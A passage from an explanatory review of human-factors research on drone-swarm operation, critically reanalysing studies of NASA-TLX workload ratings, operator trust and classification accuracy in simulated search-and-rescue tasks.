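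Two other results from the experiment are harder to dismiss. NASA-TLX scores correlated only weakly with typing performance (−0.23), and even this link may come partly from the performance subscale. They correlated just as weakly (0.23) with scores on a newer workload questionnaire, which covers 17 mental and physical resources such as short-term memory. The two questionnaires apparently measure different things, so researchers can't treat their results as interchangeable.

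### Reasons to keep the scale

Hart surveyed 550 studies that used or reviewed the NASA-TLX and concluded that it is easy to use and reliably sensitive to the changes experimenters care about. But she helped create the scale, and she did not choose the studies at random. She acknowledges that when a study finds no difference in workload, it is almost impossible to tell whether the scale missed one or there was none. The scale is still useful because its scores usually change when researchers make a task harder, even if nobody can say exactly what a score of 55 represents.

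A weak correlation between workload ratings and performance isn't necessarily a fault, since ratings that always matched performance would add no information. Hart notes that people may do well on a difficult task only under unacceptable strain, and that boredom can make a monitoring job that seems undemanding very tiring.

Hart disagrees with Bolton and colleagues about the overall score, but both see value in the separate subscales. Hart regards them as one of the scale's main strengths because they help designers find the source of a problem. Dina's unchanged raw score of 55 would suggest that the sharper picture made no difference, whereas the subscales would show that she did less mental work but was under more time pressure.

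Reporting six results increases the risk of false positives. With six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo mention the Bonferroni correction as a remedy, which would lower the threshold for each test to about 0.8%. Researchers can also reduce the risk by deciding in advance which subscales matter, for example temporal demand if the sharper pictures arrive late.

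Mansikka and Virtanen would keep the overall score but shorten the questionnaire for simulated flights. Leaving out physical demand hardly changed how the missions ranked, and the five-question and six-question raw scores had a correlation of 0.98. With only mental demand, temporal demand and frustration, the correlation with the six-question score was 0.83. Both correlations are bound to be fairly high because the short versions reuse answers from the full questionnaire. The three-question version would also suit research on perceived performance, since its workload score leaves out the performance rating.

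Comparisons with other studies need more caution. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which scores averaged 42 and varied by technology, region and setting. Dina's raw score of 55 is above that average, but this doesn't mean she was overloaded. Hart thinks researchers are a long way from finding a "redline", a score above which workload is too high.

### Ratings depend on the previous task

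Hart also warns that a very different experience just beforehand can influence how people rate a task. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested this kind of influence with simulated drone swarms. In two online studies, a total of 34 participants watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and participants then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. This single rating replaced the NASA-TLX, which participants completed only once, at the end of the second study.

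The first study had 16 participants and swarms of 4 to 20 drones. From one clip to the next, the swarm grew by two drones, shrank by two or stayed the same size. Hunt and colleagues compared ratings for swarms of the same size that followed different clips. Workload was generally the same or higher after a decrease than after no change, and the same or lower after an increase. For example, 10 drones tended to feel like more work after 12 drones than after 8. Accuracy hardly depended on the direction of the change.

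In the second study, 18 people saw swarms that ranged from 8 to 24 drones and changed by up to 16 at a time. Changes of four drones produced much the same pattern in workload as in the first study, and no clear pattern in accuracy. With changes of eight, the effect on workload largely disappeared, but accuracy fell after the swarm grew and rose after it shrank. Hunt and colleagues had predicted that larger changes would shift workload ratings further. They still count the result as support for their hypothesis, arguing that a large change shocks operators and resets their workload.

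Hunt and colleagues interpret the higher ratings after small decreases as workload left over from the larger swarm, and some participants described lingering disruption. But people may also have started from their last answer and adjusted it too little. Someone who gave 12 drones a 5 might give 10 drones a 5 too because the clips look so similar, whereas a jump from 8 drones to 20 is large enough to prompt a new rating. This would explain, without any leftover workload or reset, why the effect appeared only with small changes. The studies' results don't show which explanation is right, and the pattern itself is tentative because Hunt and colleagues reported averages and standard errors without significance tests.

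Either explanation is a reason to vary the order of conditions in an experiment. If every operator searched with blurred pictures first and sharp ones second, the ratings for the sharp pictures might partly reflect the blurred ones. The swarm studies also show why researchers need to record performance separately from workload. Small changes in swarm size affected workload ratings but had little effect on accuracy, while larger changes affected accuracy but had little effect on the ratings.

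## The drone-swarm search experiment: trust and workload

Abioye and colleagues tested whether operators trust a drone swarm more, and perform better with it, when they can get better pictures. They recruited 120 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups received low-resolution pictures of possible casualties. One group also had a button to request a high-resolution picture of the same spot, but the picture arrived after a delay.

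Seven participants had flown a drone, 55 knew a little about the technology and 58 knew nothing about it. All of them watched a ten-minute video, answered three questions to show that they had understood it, and practised for five minutes.

### The search task

The search took place in a simulator called HARIS, on a map of a park in Southampton. Participants marked areas to search, then either accepted the drones the software suggested or assigned drones themselves. When a drone flew near a target, the participant received an aerial picture and had to decide whether it showed a human casualty. The researchers had made the pictures in advance by editing people, or decoys such as trees and animals, into views of open ground. The drones did not analyse the pictures, so participants got raw data and no advice.

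The pictures were meant to be difficult. In a preliminary test, nine people classified 24 of them each and were right 64% of the time. The researchers told participants that a wrong answer could cause harm in a real search. But nobody could be harmed in the simulator, so these operators were hardly vulnerable in the sense that Lee and See's definition of trust requires.

Each participant carried out two eight-minute searches. One had 8 images (5 casualties and 3 decoys) and the other had 12 (7 casualties and 5 decoys). Half the participants did the 8-image search first. The experiment compared task densities within each participant, but compared the picture options between two separate groups.

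The researchers expected high-quality data to increase trust and the overall performance of operator and swarm, and higher task density to reduce both. Neither hypothesis was about workload, so it is safer to treat the workload result as an unplanned finding, although the researchers describe it in the abstract as confirming the initial hypothesis.

After each search, participants answered the six NASA-TLX questions, seven questions from the Jian scale and eight questions about performance.

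### Higher trust and higher workload

These were the average ratings:

| Pictures | Search | Trust | Workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low resolution only | 8 images | 2.27 | 4.13 |
| Low resolution only | 12 images | 2.09 | 4.15 |
| Button for high resolution | 8 images | 2.52 | 4.72 |
| Button for high resolution | 12 images | 2.55 | 4.95 |

Over both searches, trust averaged 2.18 without the button and 2.53 with it, and workload averaged 4.14 without it and 4.84 with it. Abioye and colleagues tested these differences with an analysis of covariance, which compares group averages after adjusting for other characteristics (here gender, age group and drone experience). The test produces F, the variation between the groups relative to the variation within them. A large F is hard to attribute to chance. F was 4.593 for trust (p < 0.05) and 8.260 for workload (p < 0.01).

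The paper doesn't give the scoring range of either questionnaire, so it is unclear whether trust was high or low. If trust was scored on the usual range of 1 to 7, both groups trusted the swarm very little, with averages close to the 2.00 that people in the large online study of the Jian scale gave a chatbot that got basic facts wrong. If it was scored from 1 to 5, the averages were nearer the middle. The workload averages can't be on the usual range of 0 to 100 unless almost everyone found the search effortless.

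Comparing the differences with the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary, shows their size without relying on the range. Trust differed by 0.28 standard deviations and workload by 0.37, which psychologists usually call small to moderate effects.

Task density had no significant effect on any of the ratings, so Abioye and colleagues rejected their second hypothesis. The gap between the two groups was wider in the 12-image search than in the 8-image search for both workload (0.80 against 0.59) and trust (0.45 against 0.25). The researchers did not report a test of whether the gaps differed significantly between the two searches.

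### Two ratings from each person

The reported F values have 1 and 239 degrees of freedom. The second number depends on how many independent observations the analysis assumes. Because 239 is one less than the number of completed questionnaires (two from each of 120 people), the analysis apparently treated the 240 questionnaires as if they came from 240 people. Someone who finds the first search tiring will probably find the second one tiring too, so their second rating adds less information than a new person's rating would. For the recorded search results, the researchers used a mixed-effects regression, which accounts for the similarity between results from the same person.

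The following calculation is not in the paper. It estimates what would happen to the F values if the analysis took the repeated ratings into account. Suppose that each rating has a variance of σ² and that a person's two ratings have a correlation of r. The variance of that person's average is then:

σ²(1 + r) / 2

Treating the ratings as independent means assuming that r is zero, which gives σ²/2. The true variance is larger by a factor of 1 + r. Since this variance is in the denominator of F:

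corrected F ≈ reported F / (1 + r)

With 120 people in two groups, F has to exceed about 3.92 to be significant at the 5% level.

| Correlation r | F for trust | p | F for workload | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.59 | 0.03 | 8.26 | 0.005 |
| 0.17 | 3.93 | 0.05 | 7.06 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 0.08 | 5.51 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 2.70 | 0.10 | 4.86 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.13 | 4.13 | 0.04 |

The trust effect is not significant if r is above about 0.17. The workload effect is significant for any value of r, but only barely if people gave identical ratings both times.

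This calculation assumes that each group had 60 people, that ratings varied about equally in both searches, and that r was the same in both groups, and it ignores the adjustment for gender, age and experience. The published averages and standard deviations suggest that the group sizes are right and the adjustment mattered little. With 120 independent ratings in each group and no adjustment, they give an F of 4.58 for trust and 8.16 for workload, almost exactly the reported values. This match also suggests that the analysis treated each person's two ratings as independent, and it is better evidence of this than the degrees of freedom, which could be a misprint.

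The paper doesn't report r, but other research suggests it is well above 0.17. In *Psychometric Properties of NASA-TLX and Index of Cognitive Activity*, 38 older adults rated the workload of the same memory tests twice, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.55 to 0.68. *Measures of Listening Effort Are Multidimensional* also found excellent consistency in repeated NASA-TLX ratings from 30 people. The two drone searches differed in task density, which would lower the correlation a little, but they took place within the same hour. There is no equivalent figure for the seven trust questions, but people's answers to the same questions about the same swarm, given twice in an hour, are unlikely to be almost unrelated.

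If r is 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.76 for the trust difference and from 0.09 to 1.31 for the workload difference. The button may well have raised trust, and 0.35 is still the best estimate of how much, but the results are also consistent with no effect on trust.

For task density, the same mistake makes the test too conservative. Everyone experienced both densities, so a high correlation (r) between a person's ratings makes the comparison more precise, and the corrected F is the reported F divided by 1 − r. The conclusion still holds because, going by the published averages, the effect of density on trust or workload would be significant only if r were above 0.9. With an r of 0.6, the confidence interval for the effect of density on workload runs from −0.18 to 0.43, so density probably mattered less than the button did.

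One reason may be that the two searches felt less different than you would expect from 8 and 12 images. Participants saw a picture only after sending a drone near the target, so they partly set their own pace. On average they classified 11.5 of the 20 targets, about 4.5 in one search and 7 in the other. Even the busier search involved only one picture every 69 seconds. A test with pictures arriving every ten seconds might have shown a large effect.

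### What the button changed

The experiment compared people who had a button for requesting sharper pictures with people who didn't, so it did not directly compare sharp pictures with blurred ones. The group with the button requested a sharper picture for 311 of its 656 classifications (47%) and made the other 53% from the same low-resolution pictures as the other group. Participants made requests more often in the 8-image search (57% of classifications) than in the 12-image search (41%), perhaps because those with more targets left to find were less willing to wait.

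Comparing the targets for which participants requested a sharper picture with the rest would not isolate the effect of sharpness, because participants chose when to press the button and presumably did so when a picture was hard to make out.

The button also changed the operator's job, because she now had to decide for each picture whether to answer immediately or ask for a better view. Asking meant waiting, but it gave her some control over the information she received. *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance* (Abioye, Hunt and colleagues, 2024) later described the experiment as a test of "adding an extra feature" to the interface, which is more accurate than the original paper's description of it as a test of data quality.

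### Explanations for higher trust

The extra trust could come from the pictures themselves, which made the swarm more useful.

Abioye and colleagues emphasise control. They noticed that the group with the button felt it had achieved more, and suggest that more features give operators more control and better tools for precise classification. They link this to trust by citing earlier findings that people trust a system more when they believe it is accurate. In this account, the button made participants feel better equipped, so they thought the search was going well and therefore trusted the swarm.

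Research on control gives this explanation mixed support. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) tested whether people would rely on an algorithm's predictions. Of those who could adjust the predictions, 73.9% chose to use the algorithm, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. Showing people how the algorithm worked had no significant effect (63.9% against 60.2%). But this experiment measured reliance, and control may affect reliance without affecting trust. In *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023), adolescents used an e-learning platform with or without a slider that adjusted the difficulty of recommended exercises. The slider had no significant effect on any measured component of trust, although adolescents with the slider wrote more about whether the exercises suited their level.

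The button might also have acted as a placebo, by making the system look more advanced. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes research in which buttons that supposedly regulated people's social media content increased their feelings of control and trust, even though the control was an illusion. This effect may be weak, however. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect than the original research had reported. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted unless it improved their actual chances.

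These results are stronger evidence against a pure placebo effect than against Abioye and colleagues' account, because people who used the drone button could see more and so had good reason to feel better equipped.

Finally, each time participants pressed the button, they could watch a drone fly to the right place and come back with the promised picture. After several presses, they had evidence that the drones do what they are told, which the other group lacked. *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust* (2025) offers some indirect support. In 20 trials with a swarm that ran an automated cloakroom, trust depended mainly on the swarm's performance and reliability, not on whether the robots moved in a grid or more organically.

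The trust ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because a single score doesn't show whether people placed the extra trust in the pictures, in the drones' ability to follow commands or in the drones' ability to find casualties.

### Explanations for higher workload

A placebo effect is unlikely to explain the higher workload, because placebos tend to lower it. *The Illusion of Performance* (2024) cites experiments in which a support tool that did nothing made people believe they performed better and lowered measures of their workload.

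The better pictures could have added work if people studied them more closely. But they should also have made the decision easier, so it isn't clear that they would have increased workload overall.

The delay seems a more likely cause of the increase. An operator who has requested a picture must either wait for it or continue the search and remember to come back. But operators made fairly few requests, averaging 2.4 each in the 8-image search and 2.8 in the 12-image search. If the delay caused the whole increase, two or three delays in eight minutes were enough to raise the average rating by 0.7 points.

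Deciding whether to press the button is a more frequent burden, because the operator has to do it for every picture, even those she doesn't ask about. It could also make her doubt answers she would otherwise have given straight away.

Separate NASA-TLX subscale scores could help show whether waiting or extra decisions raised workload, but Abioye and colleagues reported only a combined score. Waiting should have raised temporal demand and frustration most, while extra decisions should mainly have raised mental demand. The combined score may also understate the increase, because it includes the operators' rating of their own success. Participants with the button rated their performance higher on the separate questionnaire, and if they also did so on the NASA-TLX, that would normally have lowered their workload score.

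### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the picture experiment between 2024 and 2026. Hunt and colleagues, who include several researchers from that experiment, have since studied changes in swarm size. However, some experiments with other kinds of extra information are relevant to the rival explanations.

In the 2024 experiment by Abioye and colleagues, 60 people used the HARIS simulator to deliver 40 parcels within six minutes. They could add drones to go faster or remove them to save money. In one of two missions, the screen also showed an estimated completion time based on a mathematical model of the swarm. Workload averaged 4.77 with the estimate and 4.74 without it. The estimate was also extra information, but participants didn't have to request it or wait for it.

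The experiment left open whether people benefited from an accurate estimate or just from having one. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues, in *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime* (2025), therefore added a dummy version of the estimate. It looked the same, but the predicted finish was always a random 200 to 400 seconds away, even with one parcel left. Sixty new participants did the task with the dummy and with no estimate, and another 60 did it with the dummy and with the real estimate.

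| Comparison | Workload | Parcels delivered | Drones used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No estimate / real estimate | 4.74 / 4.77 | 38.80 / 39.55 | 5.79 / 6.10 |
| No estimate / dummy | 4.78 / 5.03 | 38.50 / 39.61 | 5.57 / 6.45 |
| Real estimate / dummy | 5.19 / 5.00 | 39.67 / 39.53 | 6.29 / 6.68 |

Even when the estimates were random numbers, people delivered more parcels than they did with no estimate. They used more drones to do so, which raised the cost of each delivery from £51.46 to £54.40. If the researchers had compared the model's estimates only with no estimate, they might have credited the model's accuracy with an improvement that any estimate would have produced. The same could be true of the picture button, which Abioye and colleagues never compared with a dummy version.

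None of the workload differences was significant. This suggests that an extra item on the screen isn't enough to explain the increased workload in the picture experiment, and that choosing and waiting are more likely causes. The evidence is limited because the task was different and the analysis again treated two ratings from one person as independent. Abioye and colleagues also report tests showing equivalent workload in each pair of conditions, but these are hard to rely on because the printed confidence intervals don't contain the differences they are supposed to describe. As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison mixed two kinds of information, because the interface with an estimate also showed the cost of adding or removing a drone.

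The new experiments could have provided a second look at trust, since participants completed all twelve statements of the Jian scale. But the researchers discarded the answers because Cronbach's alpha was below 0.7, far short of the 0.94 in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. Someone may have forgotten to reverse the distrust answers, which would make consistent people look inconsistent. Or participants may really have given mixed answers about a system whose estimates they doubted but whose drones worked well.

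*Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues, 2024) reports a small experiment in which ten people who work in Swedish search and rescue, nearly all of them trained drone pilots, supervised two simulated missions of about ten minutes. They reported less workload and more trust in the mission where the map included a heatmap of where a lost person was most likely to be. Like the completion estimate, the heatmap appeared without a request or a delay, so the result fits the idea that the button raised workload because of what operators had to do to get the pictures. The two kinds of information serve different purposes, though, since a heatmap shows operators where to look and a sharper picture helps them judge what they have found. Participants also saw both versions and could tell which one had the extra feature, so their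 expectations may have influenced the ratings.

### Separating the picture from the button

An experiment with five groups could tell most of these explanations apart:

| Group | Sharper picture | Wait | Button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blurred only | No | No | No |
| Sharp at once | Yes | No | No |
| Sharp after a delay | Yes | Yes | No |
| Button for a sharp picture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Button for a second blurred picture | No | Yes | Yes |

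The experimenter could pair each person in the groups without a button with someone who has the button for sharp pictures. If the person with the button requests sharp pictures of targets 3, 7 and 12, the partners automatically get them for the same three targets, either at once or after the same delay. This arrangement, which psychologists call a yoked design, gives the partners the same pictures without the choice. The partners should not get a sharp picture of every target, because people with the button asked for one only about half the time.

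If sharper pictures cause the extra trust, the "sharp at once" group should trust the swarm more than the "blurred only" group. If control causes it, people with the button for sharp pictures should report more trust than partners who automatically get the same pictures after the same delay. Comparing those partners with the "sharp at once" group would show how much workload comes from waiting.

The button for a second blurred picture would test whether having a button raises trust even when it doesn't provide a better view. It should be described only as giving "another picture", because participants who expect a sharp one would notice the difference and might trust the swarm less. This happened to some extent with the dummy estimate. Five of the 20 comments from people who had compared it with no estimate were complaints about its accuracy, compared with one in 20 for the real estimate.

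Such an experiment would need many more people. Suppose the true difference in trust is 0.35, as in the original results, and the correlation between a person's two ratings is 0.6. An experiment with 60 people per group would then have only about a 40% chance of finding a significant difference. Raising the chance to 80% would require about 165 people per group, or 825 in all.

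## The drone-swarm search experiment: perceived and measured performance

In the published counts, participants who had a button for requesting sharper pictures were much more accurate and slightly slower than those who did not. Abioye and colleagues concluded that the group with the button felt more successful but performed about the same, and in a 2024 paper on parcel deliveries they again described the result as more trust without better overall performance. If so, the button led people to overrate their own work. Whether performance was about the same depends on how much accuracy counts relative to speed.

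### How successful participants felt

Participants' ratings of performance averaged 68.85 without the button and 73.89 with it, apparently out of 100. Both groups gave slightly higher ratings after the 12-image search than after the 8-image search, but this difference was not significant.

The paper reports F(1, 239) = 3.822, p < 0.05, for the difference between the groups, but this F value actually gives a p of about 0.052. With these degrees of freedom, F has to exceed about 3.88 to be significant at the 5% level.

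The analysis also treated each person's two ratings as independent, as it did for trust and workload. If their correlation is 0.6, F falls to about 2.4, p rises to about 0.12, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 11.5 points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the button group felt more successful, though they may well have.

It is also unclear whose performance participants were rating. The paper doesn't list the eight performance questions, and it describes the answers in one place as a perception of the swarm's performance and in another as the group's perception of its own performance. These ratings could differ, because an operator might think that the drones searched well but that she judged their pictures badly.

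### Recorded results

The simulator logged every classification:

| Pictures | Search | Classified | Correct | Casualties dismissed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low resolution only | 8 images | 284 | 206 | 42 | 36 |
| Low resolution only | 12 images | 436 | 318 | 41 | 77 |
| Low resolution only | Both | 720 | 524 | 83 | 113 |
| Button for high resolution | 8 images | 253 | 207 | 29 | 17 |
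| Button for high resolution | 12 images | 403 | 363 | 20 | 20 |
| Button for high resolution | Both | 656 | 570 | 49 | 37 |

The paper gives 438 instead of 436 in the second row. This is probably a misprint, because the correct and incorrect answers in that row add up to 436, and 438 would make the group's total 722 instead of the printed 720. The false alarms are the incorrect answers minus the dismissed casualties.

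The button group was right 87% of the time and the other group 73%. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Answers from the same person are not independent, but the difference would still be statistically significant even if the 1,376 classifications held only as much information as about 138 independent ones.

Accuracy was much the same whether or not participants in the button group had asked for a better view. They were right in 274 of the 311 cases where they had (88%) and in 296 of the 345 where they hadn't (86%). Presumably they saved the button for difficult pictures, which the sharper view then made about as easy as the rest. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, gives an idea of the gain. Suppose that without the button this group would have matched the other group's 72.8%, and that its answers to the 345 pictures it left alone would have been the same. Its accuracy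 on the other 311 would then have been:

(0.728 × 656 − 296) / 311 = 0.58

So the sharper pictures may have raised accuracy on the difficult cases from 58%, not far above guessing, to 88%.

Of the 37 errors that remained after participants saw a sharper picture, 31 were real casualties that they had dismissed, compared with only 18 of the 49 errors made without one. This may be because participants mostly asked for a second look at real casualties, or because a clear picture that didn't seem to show a person made them too ready to rule one out, but the counts don't show which.

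### Casualties found

The paper reports precision and recall as averages across participants:

| Pictures | Search | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low resolution only | 8 images | 75.0% | 66.2% |
| Low resolution only | 12 images | 80.2% | 60.3% |
| Button for high resolution | 8 images | 92.1% | 63.2% |
| Button for high resolution | 12 images | 87.2% | 58.1% |

The button significantly raised precision, so participants who had it were more often right when they reported a casualty. It had no significant effect on recall. Because recall is the share of casualties that participants found, this result is the best support for the conclusion that both groups performed about equally.

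Recall here must include casualties that participants never judged, which explains why it didn't rise even though the button group dismissed far fewer casualties (49 against 83). In the 12-image search, the button group dismissed only 20 casualties. If recall covered only the casualties they judged, 58.1% would mean they found about 28, and the other 335 correct answers would have to be decoys. But there were only 300 decoys, five for each of the 60 participants.

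Recall can therefore be turned back into counts. Each group had 720 casualties to find over the two searches, assuming 60 people per group. The figures marked "estimate" are not in the paper:

| | Low resolution only | Button for high resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Casualties found (estimate) | 452 | 434 |
| Casualties dismissed | 83 | 49 |
| Casualties never judged (estimate) | 185 | 237 |
| Decoys called casualties | 113 | 37 |
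| Decoys rightly dismissed (estimate) | 72 | 136 |

As a check, these counts imply a precision of 80% and 92%, close to the published averages of about 78% and 90%.

By these estimates, the button group's 46 extra correct answers all came from identifying decoys. Compared with the other group, it dismissed 34 fewer casualties as decoys but left 52 more unreached. The button greatly improved participants' ability to tell casualties from decoys (a d′ of about 2.1 against 0.7 in signal detection theory), but those who had it judged fewer pictures.

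The lack of a significant effect on recall doesn't prove that the groups found equally many people. The paper labels the spread of the recall figures as standard deviations, but with five casualties, one person's recall can only change in steps of 20 percentage points, so the reported values (0.024 in one case) are too small. They are probably standard errors. If so, the button's effect on recall in the 8-image search could range from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 6.

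A third measure, the number of casualties detected, is harder to interpret. In the 8-image search, the group without the button detected an average of 0.74 of the casualties, or 222 people. That is more than the group's 206 correct answers of any kind, so the measure must include casualties that participants encountered but misjudged. The button group's figure fell from 0.69 in the 8-image search to 0.55 in the 12-image search, while the other group's fell less steeply, from 0.74 to 0.64. Abioye and colleagues attribute this to the wait for sharper pictures. The difference between the two falls was significant, but the button group's fall alone was not (p = 0.1).

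### Speed against accuracy

People who work faster usually make more mistakes, a pattern psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022), in *Same same but different*, point out that experimenters often ask for both speed and accuracy without saying which matters more, so participants choose their own balance. One group can then look better on speed and worse on accuracy even when the two are equally able.

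Abioye and colleagues describe their result as such a trade-off, and it is partly one. On average, the button group made one classification per 88 seconds of searching and the other group one per 80 seconds. (The paper also gives a "mean classification duration" of 284 seconds against 265, but nobody could have made six classifications in eight minutes at that rate. These figures are probably the time from the start of the search to the classification.)

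However, extra caution alone probably would not have produced such a large gain in accuracy. In one of Liesefeld and Janczyk's simulations of simple decisions, making the simulated participants more cautious lengthened their responses by 11% but raised accuracy only from 80% to 82%. The drone operators, who also had better information, took 10% longer and gained 14 points. The tasks are very different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

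### The composite score

To compare overall performance, Abioye and colleagues combined the two results into one score:

score = 0.33 × accuracy + 0.67 × speed

Accuracy is the share of classifications that were correct. Speed is the share of the available images that participants classified, correctly or not. It is calculated as the number of classifications per minute divided by the rate needed to finish every image in eight minutes (1 per minute for 8 images and 1.5 for 12).

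The following recalculation uses the published counts but is not in the paper. It assumes 60 people per group, which makes 480 images available in the 8-image search and 720 in the 12-image search. It also pools each group's answers, whereas the paper calculates each participant's accuracy first.

| Pictures | Search | Accuracy | Speed | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low resolution only | 8 images | 206/284 = 0.725 | 284/480 = 0.592 | 0.636 |
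| Low resolution only | 12 images | 318/436 = 0.729 | 436/720 = 0.606 | 0.646 |
| Button for high resolution | 8 images | 207/253 = 0.818 | 253/480 = 0.527 | 0.623 |
| Button for high resolution | 12 images | 363/403 = 0.901 | 403/720 = 0.560 | 0.672 |

Averaged over the two searches, the scores are 0.64 without the button and 0.65 with it, so the groups do come out almost equal. But this depends on the weights. The button group is ahead by 0.132 on accuracy and behind by 0.055 on speed. If accuracy has a weight of w, the groups tie when:

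w × 0.132 = (1 − w) × 0.055

w = 0.055 / (0.132 + 0.055) = 0.29

The weight of 0.33 on accuracy is only just above the value at which the two groups' scores tie, and any greater weight favours the button group. With equal weights, the button group would score 0.70 and the other group 0.66. If accuracy counted for two thirds, the scores would be 0.76 and 0.68.

The paper gives no reason for weighting speed twice as heavily as accuracy. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) calls weights "essentially value judgements" and warns that in a weighted sum, a surplus on one part can offset a deficit on another. In this score, classifying one more percent of the images offsets a two-point drop in accuracy. Someone who reached every image and guessed at random would score 0.33 × 0.5 + 0.67 × 1 = 0.84, well above either group's score.

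Some measures that combine speed and accuracy don't need chosen weights. *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* describes the inverse efficiency score, which is the average response time divided by the share of correct answers. With search time in place of response time, the score is 110 seconds per correct answer without the button (80 / 0.728) and 101 seconds with it (88 / 0.869). The button group thus gave about 9% more correct answers in the same total time (570 against 524). Liesefeld and Janczyk prefer a measure that first rescales speed and accuracy by how much they vary between participants, but the published tables don't give that variation.

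Even a count of correct answers has a drawback in a rescue, because it treats dismissing a log as equal to finding a person.

### Missed casualties and wasted searches

The right balance depends on how serious each kind of error is. But counting only the pictures that participants judged, the button group dismissed fewer casualties and raised fewer false alarms, so the blurred pictures gave worse results however the two errors are weighted.

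The comparison is closer when it includes casualties whom nobody reached. On the estimates above, the button group left 286 casualties unfound, 18 more than the other group's 268, but sent rescuers to 76 fewer decoys. The blurred pictures are therefore better if leaving one person unfound is worse than about four wasted searches (76 / 18). Most people would probably consider it much worse, but the estimated difference of 18 is uncertain enough that the true difference could easily favour the button.

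Emergency medicine tolerates many false alarms to avoid missing serious injuries. *Adherence to national trauma triage criteria in Norway* (Hoås, Majeed and colleagues, 2024) reports that the American College of Surgeons suggests hospitals fail to call a trauma team for no more than 5% of severely injured patients, but accepts a rate of needless call-outs of up to 35%. Several Norwegian studies found rates of needless call-outs between 55% and 91.5%. The drone operators dismissed roughly 16% of the casualties they judged when they didn't have the button and 10% when they did. False alarms made up 20% and 8% of their casualty calls, respectively. By the College's standard, both groups should have said "casualty" more often.

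*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), a comparison of image-recognition models, makes a similar argument. One model produced 2.2 false alarms for every object it found, but the paper argues that it may still suit search and rescue because humans can filter out the false alarms. In the drone search, the operator does that filtering, and if she reports a casualty by mistake, only a rescue team on foot can catch the error.

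The money spent on a false alarm is small compared with a life. *An agent-based model reveals lost person behavior* puts the cost of searching for 46,609 people in US national parks between 2004 and 2014 at about $51.4 million, or about $1,100 per person, though it also mentions the risk to the searchers. The bigger problem is that a false alarm keeps a team busy. Abioye and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting the balance between speed and accuracy during a mission. Teams can check doubtful pictures while some are free, but the operator should work more slowly and accurately as teams run short.

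A casualty the drones haven't reached is also better off than one the operator has dismissed. The operator can see which areas are unsearched and send drones there later, but she has no reason to go back to a picture she has ruled out. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) describe the same problem with software that looks for people in drone pictures: when it misses everyone in a picture, the result looks just like a correctly searched empty area. The composite score stops at eight minutes, so it treats a delay in reaching a casualty as a permanent loss.

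How much the delay matters depends on the emergency. The button group would have needed about a minute and a half more than its 16 minutes to classify as many pictures as the other group. A delay that short rarely affects whether a lost hiker survives. OHSU (2007), a medical university, analyzed Oregon searches and found that survival was high among people found within 17 hours, and that 99% of those found alive were found within 51 hours. *Avalanche Survival Rates in Switzerland, 1981-2020* reports that, for people buried by avalanches there between 1981 and 1991, the chance of survival was 92% in the first 15 minutes but only 30% at 35 minutes. At that rate, a delay of a minute and a half lowers the chance of survival by almost five percentage points.

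In a search that will last hours, accuracy should probably count for at least as much as speed, and with that weighting the button group comes out ahead. Giving speed two thirds of the weight makes more sense when people will die within minutes and rescuers can easily check every report.

A better system could also reduce the delay itself. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), the drones' software uses two confidence thresholds. If its confidence is above the higher threshold, the drone stops and waits for the operator. If its confidence is between the two, the drone scans the spot again by itself, and the operator looks only if she has time. She waits less for a second look, but the software can dismiss a real casualty before she sees it.

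### Whether the operators misjudged themselves

The experiment gives no good evidence that participants misjudged their performance. The button group rated its performance five points higher and was also 14 points more accurate. The researchers had warned participants about wrong classifications, but the paper does not mention telling them that speed would count twice as much as accuracy. Participants who took "performance" to mean classifying the pictures correctly had good reason to feel more successful with the button.

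If performance means the number of casualties found, the button group may have slightly overrated its own, since its recall was no higher. The mistake would be understandable, because operators can't see the people their drones never reached. But neither the difference in ratings nor the difference in recall was significant, so this is weak evidence of a mismatch between perceived and measured performance.

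Group averages also can't show how well individual participants judged their own work. Each participant searched either with the button or without it, so nobody could compare the two. The averages would look the same even if many people in both groups did badly and rated themselves highly while others did the reverse. Checking for this would require comparing each participant's rating with their own accuracy and recall, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

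## Experiments on how extra information changes confidence and accuracy

Several experiments have compared people's confidence in their answers with their accuracy, and some tracked how both changed as people received more information. Most of the experiments asked participants how likely each answer was to be right. Someone who averages 80% confidence but gets 70% of the answers right is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

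Confidence in individual answers differs from perceived performance, but researchers can check it more easily than a general rating of success, because they can subtract accuracy from it.

### More facts, little more accuracy

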